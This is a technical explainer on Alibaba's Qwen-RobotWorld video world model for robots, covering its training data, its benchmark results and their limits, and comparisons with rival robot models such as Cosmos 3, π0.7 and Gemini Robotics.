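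| Type of data | Pairs | Share of the set | Share of samples in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, one camera view | 4.3 million | 50% | 63% |
| Manipulation, two to four views side by side | 1.6 million | 19% | 3.5% |
| Driving and indoor navigation | 200,000 | 2% | 3.5% |
| General video | 2.6 million | 30% | 30% |

The model is trained mainly on manipulation, with some driving data. The team collected 1.74 million driving and walking clips, totaling 2,405 hours, but excluded nearly 90% of them from the final set. Indoor navigation contributes 6,064 simulated journeys, or about 5.8 hours of video. The technical report doesn't give the share of human-to-robot data, in which a robot repeats what a person did.

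Most of the manipulation sources are public, including DROID, RoboMIND, AgiBot World and first-person video of people cooking. One source, Qwen-Aloha, is internal, so other laboratories can't rebuild the whole set. The team counts more than 20 types of robot, from single arms with grippers to humanoids. Three of the collections alone list 15, four and four robot models, though some may overlap.

The team replaced the sources' incompatible action formats with captions. An AI model analysed each clip in five layers:

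1. The goal, meaning what should change in the scene.
2. The action in detail, including its direction, small movements such as approaching and grasping, estimated speed and force, and the camera's viewpoint.
3. The visible consequences, such as an object sliding or a cloth folding.
4. A full caption of 50 to 100 words, based on the first three layers.
5. A short caption of 15 to 30 words.

A short caption for the cup might be "External view: a single-arm robot pushes the white cup across the table to its right edge." Training uses the full and short captions equally often so that the model can handle both detailed and brief instructions. A language model checked the captions for accuracy and detail, and people reviewed some of them, especially borderline cases. If one kind of task kept producing poor captions, the team rewrote its prompt and tried again.

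The team calls this process "action-language mapping", but for robot arms it is closer to describing a video than to translating commands. The annotating model works from the video, so Qwen-RobotWorld never receives the exact joint angles in the original recordings. Driving captions, however, do use recorded paths. The annotation instructions also conflict, because they call for an estimate of force but forbid guesses about anything that isn't visible, and a camera can rarely show how hard a gripper is pushing.

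The captions describe both the action and its outcome. For example, the caption for a clip of a cup sliding to the edge of a table includes where the cup ends up. The model can therefore learn to illustrate a stated result, which is easier than predicting the result from the robot's movement. If the instruction is "Push the cup to the edge of the table", a video of the cup tipping over would contradict it, even if a real push would have tipped the cup over.

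### Why training starts with ordinary video

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learned from more than 200 million samples of natural scenes, daily life and sports from 14 video platforms, along with first-person video of people using their hands. It began by generating still images from text. The team then gradually added the harder tasks of generating video from text alone and from text plus a first frame.

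The still images are meant to teach the model what objects look like in detail. Objects in generated video often change shape as they move. For example, a cup might grow a second handle, or a robot's forearm might get longer. The team credits the images, together with Qwen2.5-VL's general knowledge that robot arms are rigid, with preventing this. The team didn't test a version without the images or with a simpler text encoder, so the contribution of each is unknown.

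The second stage adds the robot data in four phases:

1. Robots and human hands, mostly from a single viewpoint.
2. More wrist cameras and outside cameras.
3. Several synchronised views of the same event.
4. Harder and rarer tasks, such as pouring, folding and using two arms together, plus driving and navigation.

General video stays in every batch, at 30% of the mix, so that the model doesn't lose its broader knowledge while it specialises.

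The third phase trains the model to keep camera views consistent. The team places two to four synchronised videos side by side and trains the model to generate them all at once. For example, a main camera might show the cup and the table while a wrist camera shows the gripper against the cup's side. Through attention, tokens in the wrist view can draw on tokens in the main view, so the gripper can touch the cup in the same frame in both views.

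Each token also carries its position in time, height and width. Of the 128 numbers in an attention head, 16 encode time, 56 encode height and 56 encode width, because neighbouring frames are much more alike than different parts of a picture. The model treats a second camera's view as a region further to the right. It receives no camera angles and builds no explicit 3D scene, so it has to learn from examples how the views relate, and the design doesn't guarantee that they will agree. The views also share the token limit, which leaves less detail or a shorter clip for each.

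### What "push the cup to the edge" leaves open

The instruction specifies the object, the type of action and the destination. To show that the model follows instructions, the team varied these three things by changing one key word or phrase while keeping the first frame the same, and the videos changed accordingly. The team shows no such comparison for speed, force or path.

Friction, speed and the height of the push can decide what happens to a cup. Suppose the coefficient of friction between cup and table is 0.5, and the gripper stops pushing when the cup's centre is 5 cm from the edge. If the cup is moving at 0.5 metres per second, it slides another 2.5 cm and stays on the table. At 1 metre per second, it would need about 10 cm to stop, so it falls off. If the cup's base is 7 cm wide, a steady push more than 7 cm above the table tips the cup over instead of sliding it.

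Adding "slowly" and "near the base" to the instruction would rule out some of the bad pushes. But "slowly" covers a range of speeds, and the model fills in the unspecified details from its training data and the random noise it starts with. Two runs with the same image and instruction can therefore show different pushes.

In *RynnWorld-Latent*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that words are poor at specifying timing. It is hard to ask in words for the same motion with the gripper closing slightly earlier, though that small change can decide whether a grasp works. Their world model, also from Alibaba (its DAMO Academy), doesn't use text. It receives 608 numbers that summarise what changed between two video frames that are four frames apart. A separate network calculates these numbers from video, so human and robot recordings can share one format. But a person couldn't write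 such an input by hand, and the model needs further training before it can accept a particular robot's commands.

Other world models take the robot's joint positions directly. *Render the Robot, Generate the World* (Jangir, Mirakhor and colleagues, 2026) describes Doppel, which receives the planned joint positions for every frame and leaves the text prompt empty. Software first draws the robot in each of those positions from the camera's point of view. The drawings already show where the arm will go, so the model mainly has to predict what happens to the cup. On three types of robot arm, this gave more accurate video than using the joint numbers alone.

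To be this precise, Doppel needs a 3D model of the robot, a calibrated camera and a complete plan of the movement, whereas Qwen-RobotWorld needs a picture and a sentence. Even with exact joint positions, the result of the push is uncertain, because a photograph doesn't show how heavy the cup is or how slippery the table is.

Words can also work better than control signals when the actions are easy to name. *H3-World* (2026) compared ways of controlling a character and camera in video-game footage. In a sample clip, text instructions produced coordinated movement, while two methods that fed in the control signals directly produced weak or inconsistent responses. A video generator has already learned how words relate to pictures during pretraining, but it has to learn new control signals from scratch. However, a game character's moves are much easier to describe in words than the path of a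 seven-jointed robot arm.

The choice of input matters most for testing a robot controller inside a world model. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) describes the usual loop: the controller outputs a movement, the world model predicts the next images, and the controller uses them to choose its next movement. Qwen-RobotManip outputs chunks of numbers, so someone would have to turn each chunk into a sentence before Qwen-RobotWorld could use it. Two chunks that move the gripper to points 2 cm apart would probably get the same sentence, although one might grasp the cup and the other miss it.

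One mode of Qwen-RobotWorld, Scene2Robot, does receive exact movements. It turns a video of a person into a video of a robot, and the model gets two extra videos as input. One is the original recording with the person's hands masked out, and the other is a plain computer rendering of a robot making the same movements. The model combines them into a realistic video, guided by the text.

The training pairs for this mode cover 14 types of robot arm. The team added about 80,000 simulated episodes that pair plain drawings with realistic images, to teach the model to add shadows and reflections. The original recording already shows how the cup moved when the person pushed it, so in this mode the model mostly has to make the robot look right in the scene and doesn't have to predict what a new movement would do.

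### Why the video still isn't a movement

The 2026 survey *World Model for Robot Learning* distinguishes models that predict the result of low-level commands from models that use text to show the future a robot should bring about. Qwen-RobotWorld is mainly the second kind. Its video of the cup can serve as a goal, but other software has to find the joint movements that achieve it.

One option is an inverse dynamics model, a network that estimates the movement between successive frames. It depends on the robot in the video moving as a real one could. If the generated arm jumps slightly between frames, the network may turn the jump into a jerk that the motors can't follow. *EVA* (2026) trained a video model to generate smoother, more feasible motion, and physical robots then completed more tasks. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) found that distorted arms in the generated video also cause failures. If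 an arm changes length, for instance, no set of joint angles on the real robot can match it.

Another option is to measure the movement in the video. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dream.exe*, did this in five steps:

1. Find the gripper and the object in the first frame.
2. Track points on both through the video.
3. Estimate how far each point is from the camera, which gives its position in space.
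4. Calculate the path and orientation of the gripper.
5. Work out when the gripper opened and closed from how the object moved relative to it.

The third step is a weak point because a flat image doesn't record how far things are from the camera. With a typical camera, a gripper that moves 60 pixels across the picture might have moved 5 cm if it is half a metre away, or 10 cm if it is a metre away. In the cup example, the extra 5 cm could push the cup off the edge.

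The Dream.exe team measured this problem using recordings of a simulated robot actually doing the tasks, so the motion in the video was correct. The robot succeeded at 60.4% of the tasks when software estimated the distances, and at 98.1% when it had the true distances from the simulator. The team didn't test Qwen-RobotWorld, but any system that recovers movements from its videos in this way would have the same problem, in addition to any mistakes in the videos.

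The resulting path also has to suit the actual robot. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) cautions that world models can generate plausible futures without accounting for a robot's physical limits. An arm in a video might reach the far edge of the table when the real arm is 10 cm too short. The video is also complete before the robot starts to move, so if the cup is heavier than it looked, the robot can adjust by pushing harder only if its controller keeps checking new camera images.

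## How accurate and useful are Qwen-RobotWorld's predictions?

In the Qwen team's comparisons, Qwen-RobotWorld ranked first on two of four video benchmarks and below general-purpose video generators on the other two. All four benchmarks score only the videos, and the team reports no experiment in which a real or simulated robot did better because of the model. Other groups have measured such gains with their own world models, but have also found that a world model can show a failed grasp as a success.

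### What the four benchmarks score

In each benchmark, a model generates a video from a starting image and a text prompt, and software scores the video. *EWMBench* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the video with a recording of a real robot doing the same task. DreamGen Bench, from *DreamGen* (2025), uses images of a humanoid robot and checks whether the video follows the prompt and looks physically plausible. *WorldModelBench* (2025) and Nvidia's PBench cover more than robots.

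The table gives Qwen-RobotWorld's results beside the strongest rivals in the team's comparisons.

| Benchmark | What it scores | Qwen-RobotWorld | Strongest rivals | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWMBench | Stable scene, gripper's path, match with the instruction | 4.60 of 8 | LVP 4.05, Sora 2 3.89 | 1st of 11 |
| DreamGen Bench | Following instructions, physical plausibility | 4.95 of 6 | LVP 4.76, WoW 4.73 | 1st of 6 |
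| WorldModelBench | Following instructions, visual quality, five kinds of physical error | 8.99 of 10 | Wan2.6 9.27, Veo 3 9.25 | 3rd of 11 |
| PBench | Visual quality, correct content | 0.804 of 1 | Veo 3 0.827, Kling 2.6 0.821 | 4th of 11 |

### How closely do the videos match a real robot's movements?

EWMBench adds up eight scores between 0 and 1. One measures whether the background and objects stay stable. Three compare the gripper's path with the recorded one, measuring how far apart they get, whether the movements come in the right order and at the right time, and whether speed and acceleration match. Another three rely on a multimodal language model that describes the video and looks for illogical events. The last is higher when the videos differ more from each other.

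Qwen-RobotWorld scored 0.566 for keeping close to the recorded path, well above the runner-up, LVP (Large Video Planner), which scored 0.425. But more than half of Qwen-RobotWorld's overall lead over LVP comes from the score for speed and acceleration, where it got 0.34 and LVP got only 0.04. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored slightly higher than Qwen-RobotWorld on that measure.

Under Hu and colleagues' rules, each model makes three videos per episode, and only the one whose path is closest to the recording counts. This helps every model, but someone who needs a prediction has no recording to compare the videos with. The Qwen team's version of the test also has only 21 episodes, so a single faulty one could explain the gap between LVP's logic score of 0.952 and Qwen-RobotWorld's perfect 1.

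The test is also close to the training data. Its episodes come from AgiBot World, one of Qwen-RobotWorld's training sources, and the team doesn't say whether it excluded them from training. *PrimeSim* (2026), which describes a rival world model also trained on AgiBot World, warns that the rival's EWMBench scores don't measure transfer to unfamiliar settings.

The Qwen team's table omits two strong rivals, EnerVerse-FT and LTX-FT, both fine-tuned for robot video. Hu and colleagues had already reported scores of 4.70 and 4.55 for them. The table's row for Nvidia's Cosmos matches Hu and colleagues' row, so it was almost certainly taken from their results. Those results used ten tasks with ten episodes each, according to *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026), while the public version of the benchmark has 21 episodes from seven tasks. Because of this difference, EnerVerse-FT's 4.70 doesn't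 prove that it is better than Qwen-RobotWorld, and the Qwen team's comparison with Cosmos isn't strictly fair. On the 21 public episodes, the newer Cosmos 3 Nano scores a total of 3.95, still well below Qwen-RobotWorld.

Later models have scored higher than Qwen-RobotWorld. *PrimeSim* lists Thinker-WM at 4.66 with text instructions, a lead too small to mean much. With the robot's recorded movements as input, Thinker-WM scored 5.03 and PrimeSim 6.09. These higher scores aren't directly comparable with the text-based ones, because recorded movements should make the gripper's path easier to reproduce, but they do suggest that text instructions leave out a lot of detail about how the robot moves.

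### Where did it lose?

Qwen-RobotWorld had the highest total on DreamGen Bench but led on only three of the benchmark's six scores. In unfamiliar places, it scored 0.79 for following instructions, compared with 0.93 for GigaWorld. With unfamiliar behaviours, it scored 0.83, while LVP scored 0.89.

Fine-tuning makes a large difference on this benchmark. In the original *DreamGen* tests, GPT-4o judged how well four general video models followed instructions on the GR1, the benchmark's humanoid robot, and none scored above 7%. After fine-tuning on 100 recordings of the robot, Cosmos scored between 60% and 90%. The Qwen team compares its model with a fine-tuned Cosmos but doesn't say whether it also fine-tuned Qwen-RobotWorld on the GR1.

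On WorldModelBench, a judge model fine-tuned on human ratings awards up to 3 points for following the instruction, 2 for visual quality and 5 for avoiding physical errors. Qwen-RobotWorld scored below Google's Veo 3 and Alibaba's own Wan2.6. It ranked first among open-source models, but only 0.05 points ahead of Cosmos. The benchmark has five physics categories. The Qwen team claims perfect physics scores "across all four categories", which leaves out the check for objects passing through one another, where the model scored 0.94.

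PBench averages a visual-quality score with a content score, for which a vision-language model answers questions about the video. Qwen-RobotWorld came third on content but seventh on visual quality, and its aesthetic score was the lowest of all 11 models. The team attributes this to the model's lower output resolution. Qwen-RobotWorld's overall lead over Cosmos was 0.002. *CausalWM* (2026) reports that its team couldn't exactly reproduce the leaderboard scores on a similar benchmark, so a gap that small is no reason to choose one model over the other.

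Qwen2.5-VL judges the videos on PBench and for much of DreamGen Bench, and it also encodes Qwen-RobotWorld's instructions. If it misinterprets an instruction, Qwen-RobotWorld could generate the wrong video and the judge could still accept it. *DreamGen* reports a correlation of over 90% between automatic and human ratings of instruction following, but warns that its judges sometimes hallucinate, especially about physics. Scoring the same videos with an unrelated judge would show whether sharing a model affects the scores.

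### No ablations, and zero-shot tests without scores

The Qwen team reports no ablations for Qwen-RobotWorld. These tests remove one part of a model or its training to measure what that part contributes. Without them, it is unclear whether the model's good results come from the five-layer captions, the order of training, the choice of text encoder or simply the large amount of robot video.

The Qwen-RobotWorld paper describes two zero-shot tests. In the first, Qwen-RobotWorld, LVP and Cosmos2.5-14B received the same starting images and instructions for four tasks on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The tasks were inserting a component into a housing, wiping up a stain, sorting fruit onto plates of matching colours and cleaning a whiteboard. According to the team, LVP more often left a task unfinished, and Cosmos more often departed from complex instructions. The evidence is one set of sample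 frames per task.

The second test uses RoboTwin-IF, the simulated benchmark for following instructions. The team mentions a "quantitative RoboTwin-IF finding" but gives no number and shows no rival model for comparison. Qwen-RobotWorld's training data also included a small amount of RoboTwin video, so the simulator wasn't new to the model.

The team also shows sample videos of driving, indoor navigation and human movements transferred to eight types of robot. The driving and navigation samples come from datasets used in training, and the team doesn't say whether it excluded those clips from training.

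### Why a convincing video can still be wrong

Most robot recordings show successful attempts, so a model trained on them may show a cup rising with the gripper even when the fingers closed beside it. Each frame of this impossible event can still look realistic.

*PAI-Bench* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that video generators with strong visual quality often do poorly on physics. Qwen-RobotWorld's own results also show that visual quality and accurate movement don't always go together. It had the worst aesthetic score on PBench but the closest gripper paths on EWMBench. LVP had the best visual quality on PBench but scored close to zero for matching a robot's speed.

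The physics checks in WorldModelBench are also too easy to reveal much. Every model in the Qwen team's table scored at least 0.98 on three of the five. A video in which little happens can do well on them because it has few chances to break a physical law. Kling 2.6 had a perfect physics score but the worst score for following instructions.

A stricter test, WorldSimProbe, checks whether objects respond correctly when a robot pushes, pulls, rotates, shakes or drops them. In the PrimeSim team's comparison, which didn't include Qwen-RobotWorld, five earlier models scored between 22 and 25 out of 100, and PrimeSim scored 37.

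Image-quality checks also miss many faults in how the robot is shown. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) describes automatic checks on more than 10,000 clips generated by early versions of a model. The image-quality check rejected 0.9% of the clips, while the check on the gripper's visibility rejected 7.3% and the check on the arm's structure rejected 3.5%.

The Qwen team says its model's lower resolution is "fully sufficient for downstream robot control tasks", but it didn't test this on a robot. Such tests are rare in the field. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena and Wanaskar, 2026) catalogued 160 benchmarks and found only four that turn a prediction into an action that a robot carries out.

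### Can it make useful training data?

The first of the three uses that the Qwen team proposes for Qwen-RobotWorld is generating training data for robot models, but the team reports no gain from it. Qwen-RobotManip would be an obvious test case, but the team lists no Qwen-RobotWorld videos in that model's training data.

*DreamGen* provides evidence that the idea can work. It fine-tuned a video model on 2,884 recordings of the GR1 picking things up and putting them down, then used the model to generate 50 videos of each of 14 new behaviours, such as ironing a shirt and watering flowers. An inverse dynamics model estimated the robot's movements from the videos, and a controller trained on the results. On the physical robot, the average score rose from 11.2% to 43.2%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks.

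The gain is large, and nobody had to demonstrate the new behaviours. But the method still needed real recordings of that robot to train both the video model and the inverse dynamics model. It also took a lot of computing. Generating 240,000 samples for a simulated benchmark took 54 hours on 1,500 Nvidia L40 chips, or about 20 chip-minutes per sample.

The same work gives some reason to take Qwen-RobotWorld's DreamGen Bench result seriously. The developers trained controllers on about 7,000 videos from each of several video models, and the models with better benchmark scores tended to produce better controllers. But half of those models hadn't been fine-tuned on the robot and scored very low, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between tuned and untuned models. It doesn't establish that Qwen-RobotWorld, which scored 4.95, would produce a better controller than LVP, which scored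 4.76.

WorldArena, a benchmark platform from several Chinese universities, tests this use more directly, with a separate track for world models used as data sources. WoW, a model from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, temporarily led that track in June 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Embodied World Model for Humanoid Robots Tops Industrial Data Engine Leaderboard* (2026). WoW scored below Qwen-RobotWorld on all four of the Qwen team's benchmarks. The two models may not have competed against each other on WorldArena, so WoW's lead there doesn't make it the better data source, but testing both there would be a good way to compare them.

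### Can it test a controller without a robot?

The Qwen team reports no test of this use either, and Qwen-RobotWorld is poorly suited to it because a controller's exact movements have to be put into words. Studies have found problems even in world models that take movements directly.

*DreamTrue* (2026) compared generated videos with a simulator on three two-armed tasks, using 240 sequences of movements from four controllers. People judged whether each video showed a success. The baseline world model often showed failed grasps as completed tasks. Its estimates followed this line, where x is the true success rate and y the estimate:

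y = 0.919x + 0.087

A controller that never succeeded would appear to succeed about 9% of the time, and one that succeeded 10% of the time would appear to succeed 18% of the time. At a true success rate of 90%, the estimate is almost right. Additional training by DreamTrue's developers reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

An error like this doesn't change the controllers' ranking if it affects them all the same way. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that the ranking can help developers decide which controller to improve even when the predicted success rates are inaccurate.

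But world models can also rank controllers in the wrong order. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested three controllers on 17 tasks inside five world models. When the world models generated video in only two steps, some of them ranked Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA performed better on real robots.

The best results are much more encouraging. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes HF-WM, a world model designed to capture failures as well as successes, and compares its predictions with real results for six controllers in 90 sessions each. GPT-5 judged the videos. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The ranking error was 0.002, equivalent to swapping one pair of controllers whose real success rates differed by 0.6 percentage points.

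HF-WM received each controller's sequence of movements along with the first image, so the controllers didn't have to react to generated images, which could lead them further off course with each step. Six controllers are also a small sample. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a world model tuned on familiar controllers may misrank one that gets into new situations or benefits from a flaw in the simulation.

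Anyone who wants to use Qwen-RobotWorld this way would first need to run several controllers, including some that often fail, on a real robot and check that the model ranks them correctly.

### Can it help a robot choose what to do?

For the third use, a planner would propose several actions in words, Qwen-RobotWorld would generate a video of each, and another model would choose the best result. The Qwen team doesn't report whether a robot makes better choices with the videos than without them.

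The model's training captions include outcomes, so it may show every plan succeeding, even "put the mug in the drawer" when the drawer is locked. To avoid this, the planner would have to describe only the movement, which most of the training captions don't do.

Speed could also rule out this use while a robot is working. The Qwen team doesn't give a generation time. The PrimeSim team measured CausalWM, which, like Qwen-RobotWorld, works from text and a first frame, at 0.66 frames per second on one Nvidia A100 chip. At that rate, a 25-frame video takes 38 seconds, and comparing five plans one after another takes more than three minutes. PrimeSim generated 33 frames for each of three cameras in 3.2 seconds, but it needs the robot's planned movements as input. Its developers also trained it to generate video in four steps instead of 50.

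## How does the suite compare with rival robot models?

No published test appears to compare Qwen-Robot with the newest systems from Google DeepMind or Physical Intelligence, so it is unclear who leads. Alibaba's suite uses a separate model for each of three jobs, while Nvidia has put all three into one model. Alibaba had also built a single model for two of the jobs only weeks before it launched the suite.

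### Can one model do all three jobs?

In *Cosmos 3*, published in June 2026, Nvidia gives the example of a home robot cleaning a dining table. With separate models, the robot needs one to find the dishes and make a plan, another to move its arms and a third to predict the effects of its movements. Nvidia calls this "suboptimal and computationally wasteful", because understanding a scene and predicting its future depend on much of the same knowledge.

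Cosmos 3 consists of two networks of equal size that run side by side. One, the reasoner, handles text and images, as a vision-language model does. The other, the generator, starts from noise and produces video, sound or movements. In every layer, the generator can use the reasoner's tokens, but not the reverse.

The model represents a movement as an action token between two successive video tokens. The task the model performs depends on which tokens the user supplies and which start as noise.

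| What the user supplies | What the model generates | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Opening image and planned movements | Video | Predicting what the movements would do |
| Video | Movements | Working out which movements produced the video |
| Opening image and instruction | Movements and video | Controlling a robot |

Qwen-RobotWorld does a version of the first job, using a sentence in place of exact movements. Cosmos 3, by contrast, can test a controller's exact movements without anyone having to put them into words. Qwen-RobotWorld relies on other software for the second job, and Qwen-RobotManip does the third.

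Nvidia fine-tuned the 16-billion-parameter version, Cosmos3-Nano, to control a Franka arm and tested it on RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks. With specific instructions, it succeeded in 39.7% of attempts, compared with 28.1% for π0.5. A copy that skipped an earlier round of training on movements from robots, cars, cameras and human hands scored 30.2%. That round clearly helped, but it included robot recordings, so the test doesn't show how much of the 9.5-point gain came from the car or hand data.

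Nvidia ran a smaller experiment to separate the effects of the sources, training the model on pairs of data types while keeping the amount of target data the same. Recordings from one robot arm, the Google Robot, improved predicted video of another, the WidowX, by 1.39 decibels on a standard measure of picture accuracy. Video of human hands improved predictions for the AgiBot humanoid by only 0.13 decibels. Some other pairs brought little or mixed benefit, so the benefit of combining data seems to depend heavily on which types are combined.

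Cosmos 3 is also less unified in practice than its design suggests. The version that scored 39.7% was fine-tuned for one arm, one job and one control frequency, and Nvidia released other versions for making images and video. A robot that needed the best version for each job would still have to run several models.

The two released sizes of the rival Cosmos 3 started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, the model behind Qwen-RobotNav. They also use a video encoder from Alibaba's Wan family.

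### The single model that Alibaba built first

News reports described Qwen-Robot as Alibaba's first suite of AI models for robots, but the company had already built individual robot models. Its mapping business had built the navigation model ABot-N0, and the Qwen team published *Qwen-VLA* in May 2026. Several Qwen-VLA contributors also worked on Qwen-RobotManip and Qwen-RobotNav.

Qwen-VLA controls robot arms and steers mobile robots with one set of parameters. Its backbone is Qwen3.5-4B, which Qwen-RobotManip also uses. It adds a flow-matching action module with about 1.15 billion parameters, which can output joint angles, gripper movements, waypoints or the motion of human hands. Text at the start of the prompt specifies the robot, the type of control and the number of steps to predict. The model doesn't generate video, although the team mentions predicting future images alongside movements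 as a possible extension.

The team fits these outputs into one format by putting each robot's numbers in the first slots of a fixed-length list and filling the rest with zeros. The same slot can therefore hold a joint angle for one robot and a distance for another, and the prompt has to indicate which it is. Qwen-RobotManip's 80-slot template avoids this ambiguity.

The table compares Qwen-VLA's success rates, in percent, with those of the specialised models. In the last column, the first three scores are from Qwen-RobotManip and the other two are from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-RobotNav using one camera.

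| Test | Qwen-VLA | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 97.9 | 99.1 |
| RoboTwin, easy | 86.1 | 93.4 |
| RoboTwin, hard | 87.2 | 92.5 |
| R2R | 57.5 | 66.9 |
| RxR | 59.6 | 71.3 |

The specialised models did better on every test, especially in navigation. Qwen-VLA's abstract makes the navigation gap look smaller by giving 69.0% for R2R. That figure counts a route as a success if the robot came close enough to the goal at any point, even if it stopped elsewhere.

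These gaps don't prove that separate models are better. Navigation made up only 7.5% of Qwen-VLA's pretraining mix, so Qwen-RobotNav may have won because it had more relevant data. Qwen-VLA also used the same parameters for all five tests, whereas the team fine-tuned Qwen-RobotManip on each benchmark's demonstrations.

The Qwen team acknowledges that combining the jobs has a drawback, because training for action can "modestly regress" some language and navigation results. It suggests "modular specialization" as one remedy. The suite's separate models fit that suggestion. The team didn't train a version of Qwen-VLA without navigation data, so it is unknown whether learning to navigate helped or hurt the model's control of arms.

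Even Qwen-VLA benefited from some separate training. The team first trained the action module to produce movements from text alone, which raised the success rate on a simulated test with a WidowX arm from 60.9% to 71.1%. The module could learn the patterns of movement before it had to connect them to a camera view.

### What does Alibaba gain by keeping the models apart?

With separate models, developers can choose a size for each job. A wheeled robot that only navigates can use the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen-RobotNav and does not need a video generator ten times as large. Developers can also replace one part without retraining the others, as the Qwen team did when it gave Qwen-RobotNav a newer planner.

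The drawback of using separate models is duplication. Each model in the suite uses a different Qwen vision-language model, so a system that ran all three would hold 33 to 39 billion parameters, compared with 16 billion for Cosmos3-Nano. Training one model also doesn't update the others. If Qwen-RobotManip learned that a certain drawer sticks, Qwen-RobotWorld would still generate videos of the drawer opening smoothly.

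Separate models also have to pass information to one another, and the suite's models weren't trained to do this. Qwen-RobotManip has no input for a goal image, so a video from Qwen-RobotWorld couldn't guide it directly. No published test appears to run all three models together. The Qwen team's combined system pairs Qwen-RobotNav with a planner and tools from outside the suite, so nobody has measured how often the suite's own models fail to pass information to one another.

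Physical Intelligence also uses separate models, but it trained one to use the other's output. Its *π0.7* (2026) describes a VLA model whose prompt can include a picture of how the scene should look at the end of the current step. A separate world model generates these pictures as the robot works. The company used the two models together to have a robot load a sweet potato into an air fryer.

Google DeepMind divides the work between a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER, and a VLA model, Gemini Robotics. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says that the reasoning model can detect failures from live video, such as a spill mid-task. A robot needs this kind of check when one model hands over to another. Separate models are common among Alibaba's rivals, but Google and Physical Intelligence have shown theirs working together on physical robots.

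### What can the newest rivals do?

The Qwen team's main baseline, π0.5, was 14 months old when Alibaba launched the suite. Physical Intelligence had published π0.7 in April 2026, but outside developers had limited means of testing it. The company opened a beta service for its latest models on 13 October, according to its list of releases. Customers can upload data, fine-tune a model and control their own robots through the cloud.

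π0.7 is similar in size to Qwen-RobotManip. It has a 4-billion-parameter backbone, Google's Gemma 3, and an action module with 860 million parameters, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Its prompt can specify how fast and how well to do a task, as well as what to do. This lets the developers train on clumsy attempts, because a label marks them as low quality and the model doesn't learn to treat them as good examples.

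π0.7's most impressive result is folding shirts with a pair of UR5e arms. Physical Intelligence had recordings of a small two-armed robot folding laundry, but none of the much heavier UR5e arms doing so. π0.7 succeeded as often as expert operators did on their first try with the UR5e arms. Those operators had an average of 375 hours of practice at controlling robots. Qwen-RobotManip's 55% success rate after a switch of robots comes from a similar test with easier tasks, such as stacking plates.

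π0.7 has clear limits as well. When the robot received only the instruction to load the sweet potato into the air fryer, it made a few false starts and didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through each step.

Google DeepMind has released two generations of robot models since the Qwen reports. Gemini Robotics 2, announced on 30 July in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), controls a humanoid's whole body. Its success rate varies widely by task. With a five-fingered hand, it was 92% for unscrewing a light bulb and 36% for screwing one in, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

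Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on 10 November. Google tested it on physical robots in more than 200 tasks, including tying bows and transferring liquids, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. These are presumably relative increases, so a 100% gain could mean a rise from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%.

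Nvidia has a separate line of robot controllers called GR00T. The Qwen-VLA and Cosmos 3 teams both tested GR00T N1.6, while Qwen-RobotManip's comparisons used the older N1.5. For navigation alone, Mistral AI's Robostral Navigate is a stronger rival than any of these.

Among models from Chinese developers, Dexmal's DM0 came closest to Qwen-RobotManip on RoboChallenge. LingBot-VA, from Ant Group's robotics company Robbyant, predicts video and movements together, as Cosmos 3 does. On DOMINO, a simulated test with moving objects, LingBot-VA succeeded in 24.1% of attempts without training on such tasks, compared with 7.5% for π0.5. Qwen-VLA scored 26.6% under the same conditions without generating video, although predicting the next images might be expected to help with moving objects.

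| System | Inputs | Robots | Access | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotManip | Images, instruction, description and state of the robot | One- and two-armed robots | Weights not released | 45% on 30 physical tasks in an outside test |
| π0.7 | Images, instruction, goal images, labels for speed and quality | Fixed and mobile robots with two arms, among others | Latest company models in a cloud beta | Folding laundry with arms that had no folding data |
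| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Images, instruction | Humanoids, among others | Google's robotics partners | 96% in a trial on car production lines |
| Cosmos 3 | Text, images, video, movements | Arms, humanoids, cars | Open weights and code | 39.7% on 120 simulated tasks |
| GR00T N1.6 | Images, instruction, state of the robot | Arms, humanoids | Open weights | 49.9% on 24 simulated humanoid tasks |

### Why can't the success rates be ranked?

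The 96% in the table comes from a trial with the carmaker Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik at factories in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them. Gemini Robotics ER kept track of the job, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

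This is better evidence of usefulness in a factory than anything Alibaba has reported for Qwen-RobotManip. But Gemini's result can't be compared directly with Qwen-RobotManip's 45%, because the trial covered one job that the companies had chosen in advance, while the 45% is an average over 30 tasks that Alibaba didn't choose.

Google also hasn't disclosed the number of attempts, as 凤凰网 points out. If the robot succeeded 24 times out of 25, the 95% interval for its true success rate would be about 80% to almost 100%. With 960 successes out of 1,000, it would be 95% to 97%. The definition of an attempt matters just as much. If 96% is the success rate per bracket and each bracket is independent, the robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake only about 66% of the time.

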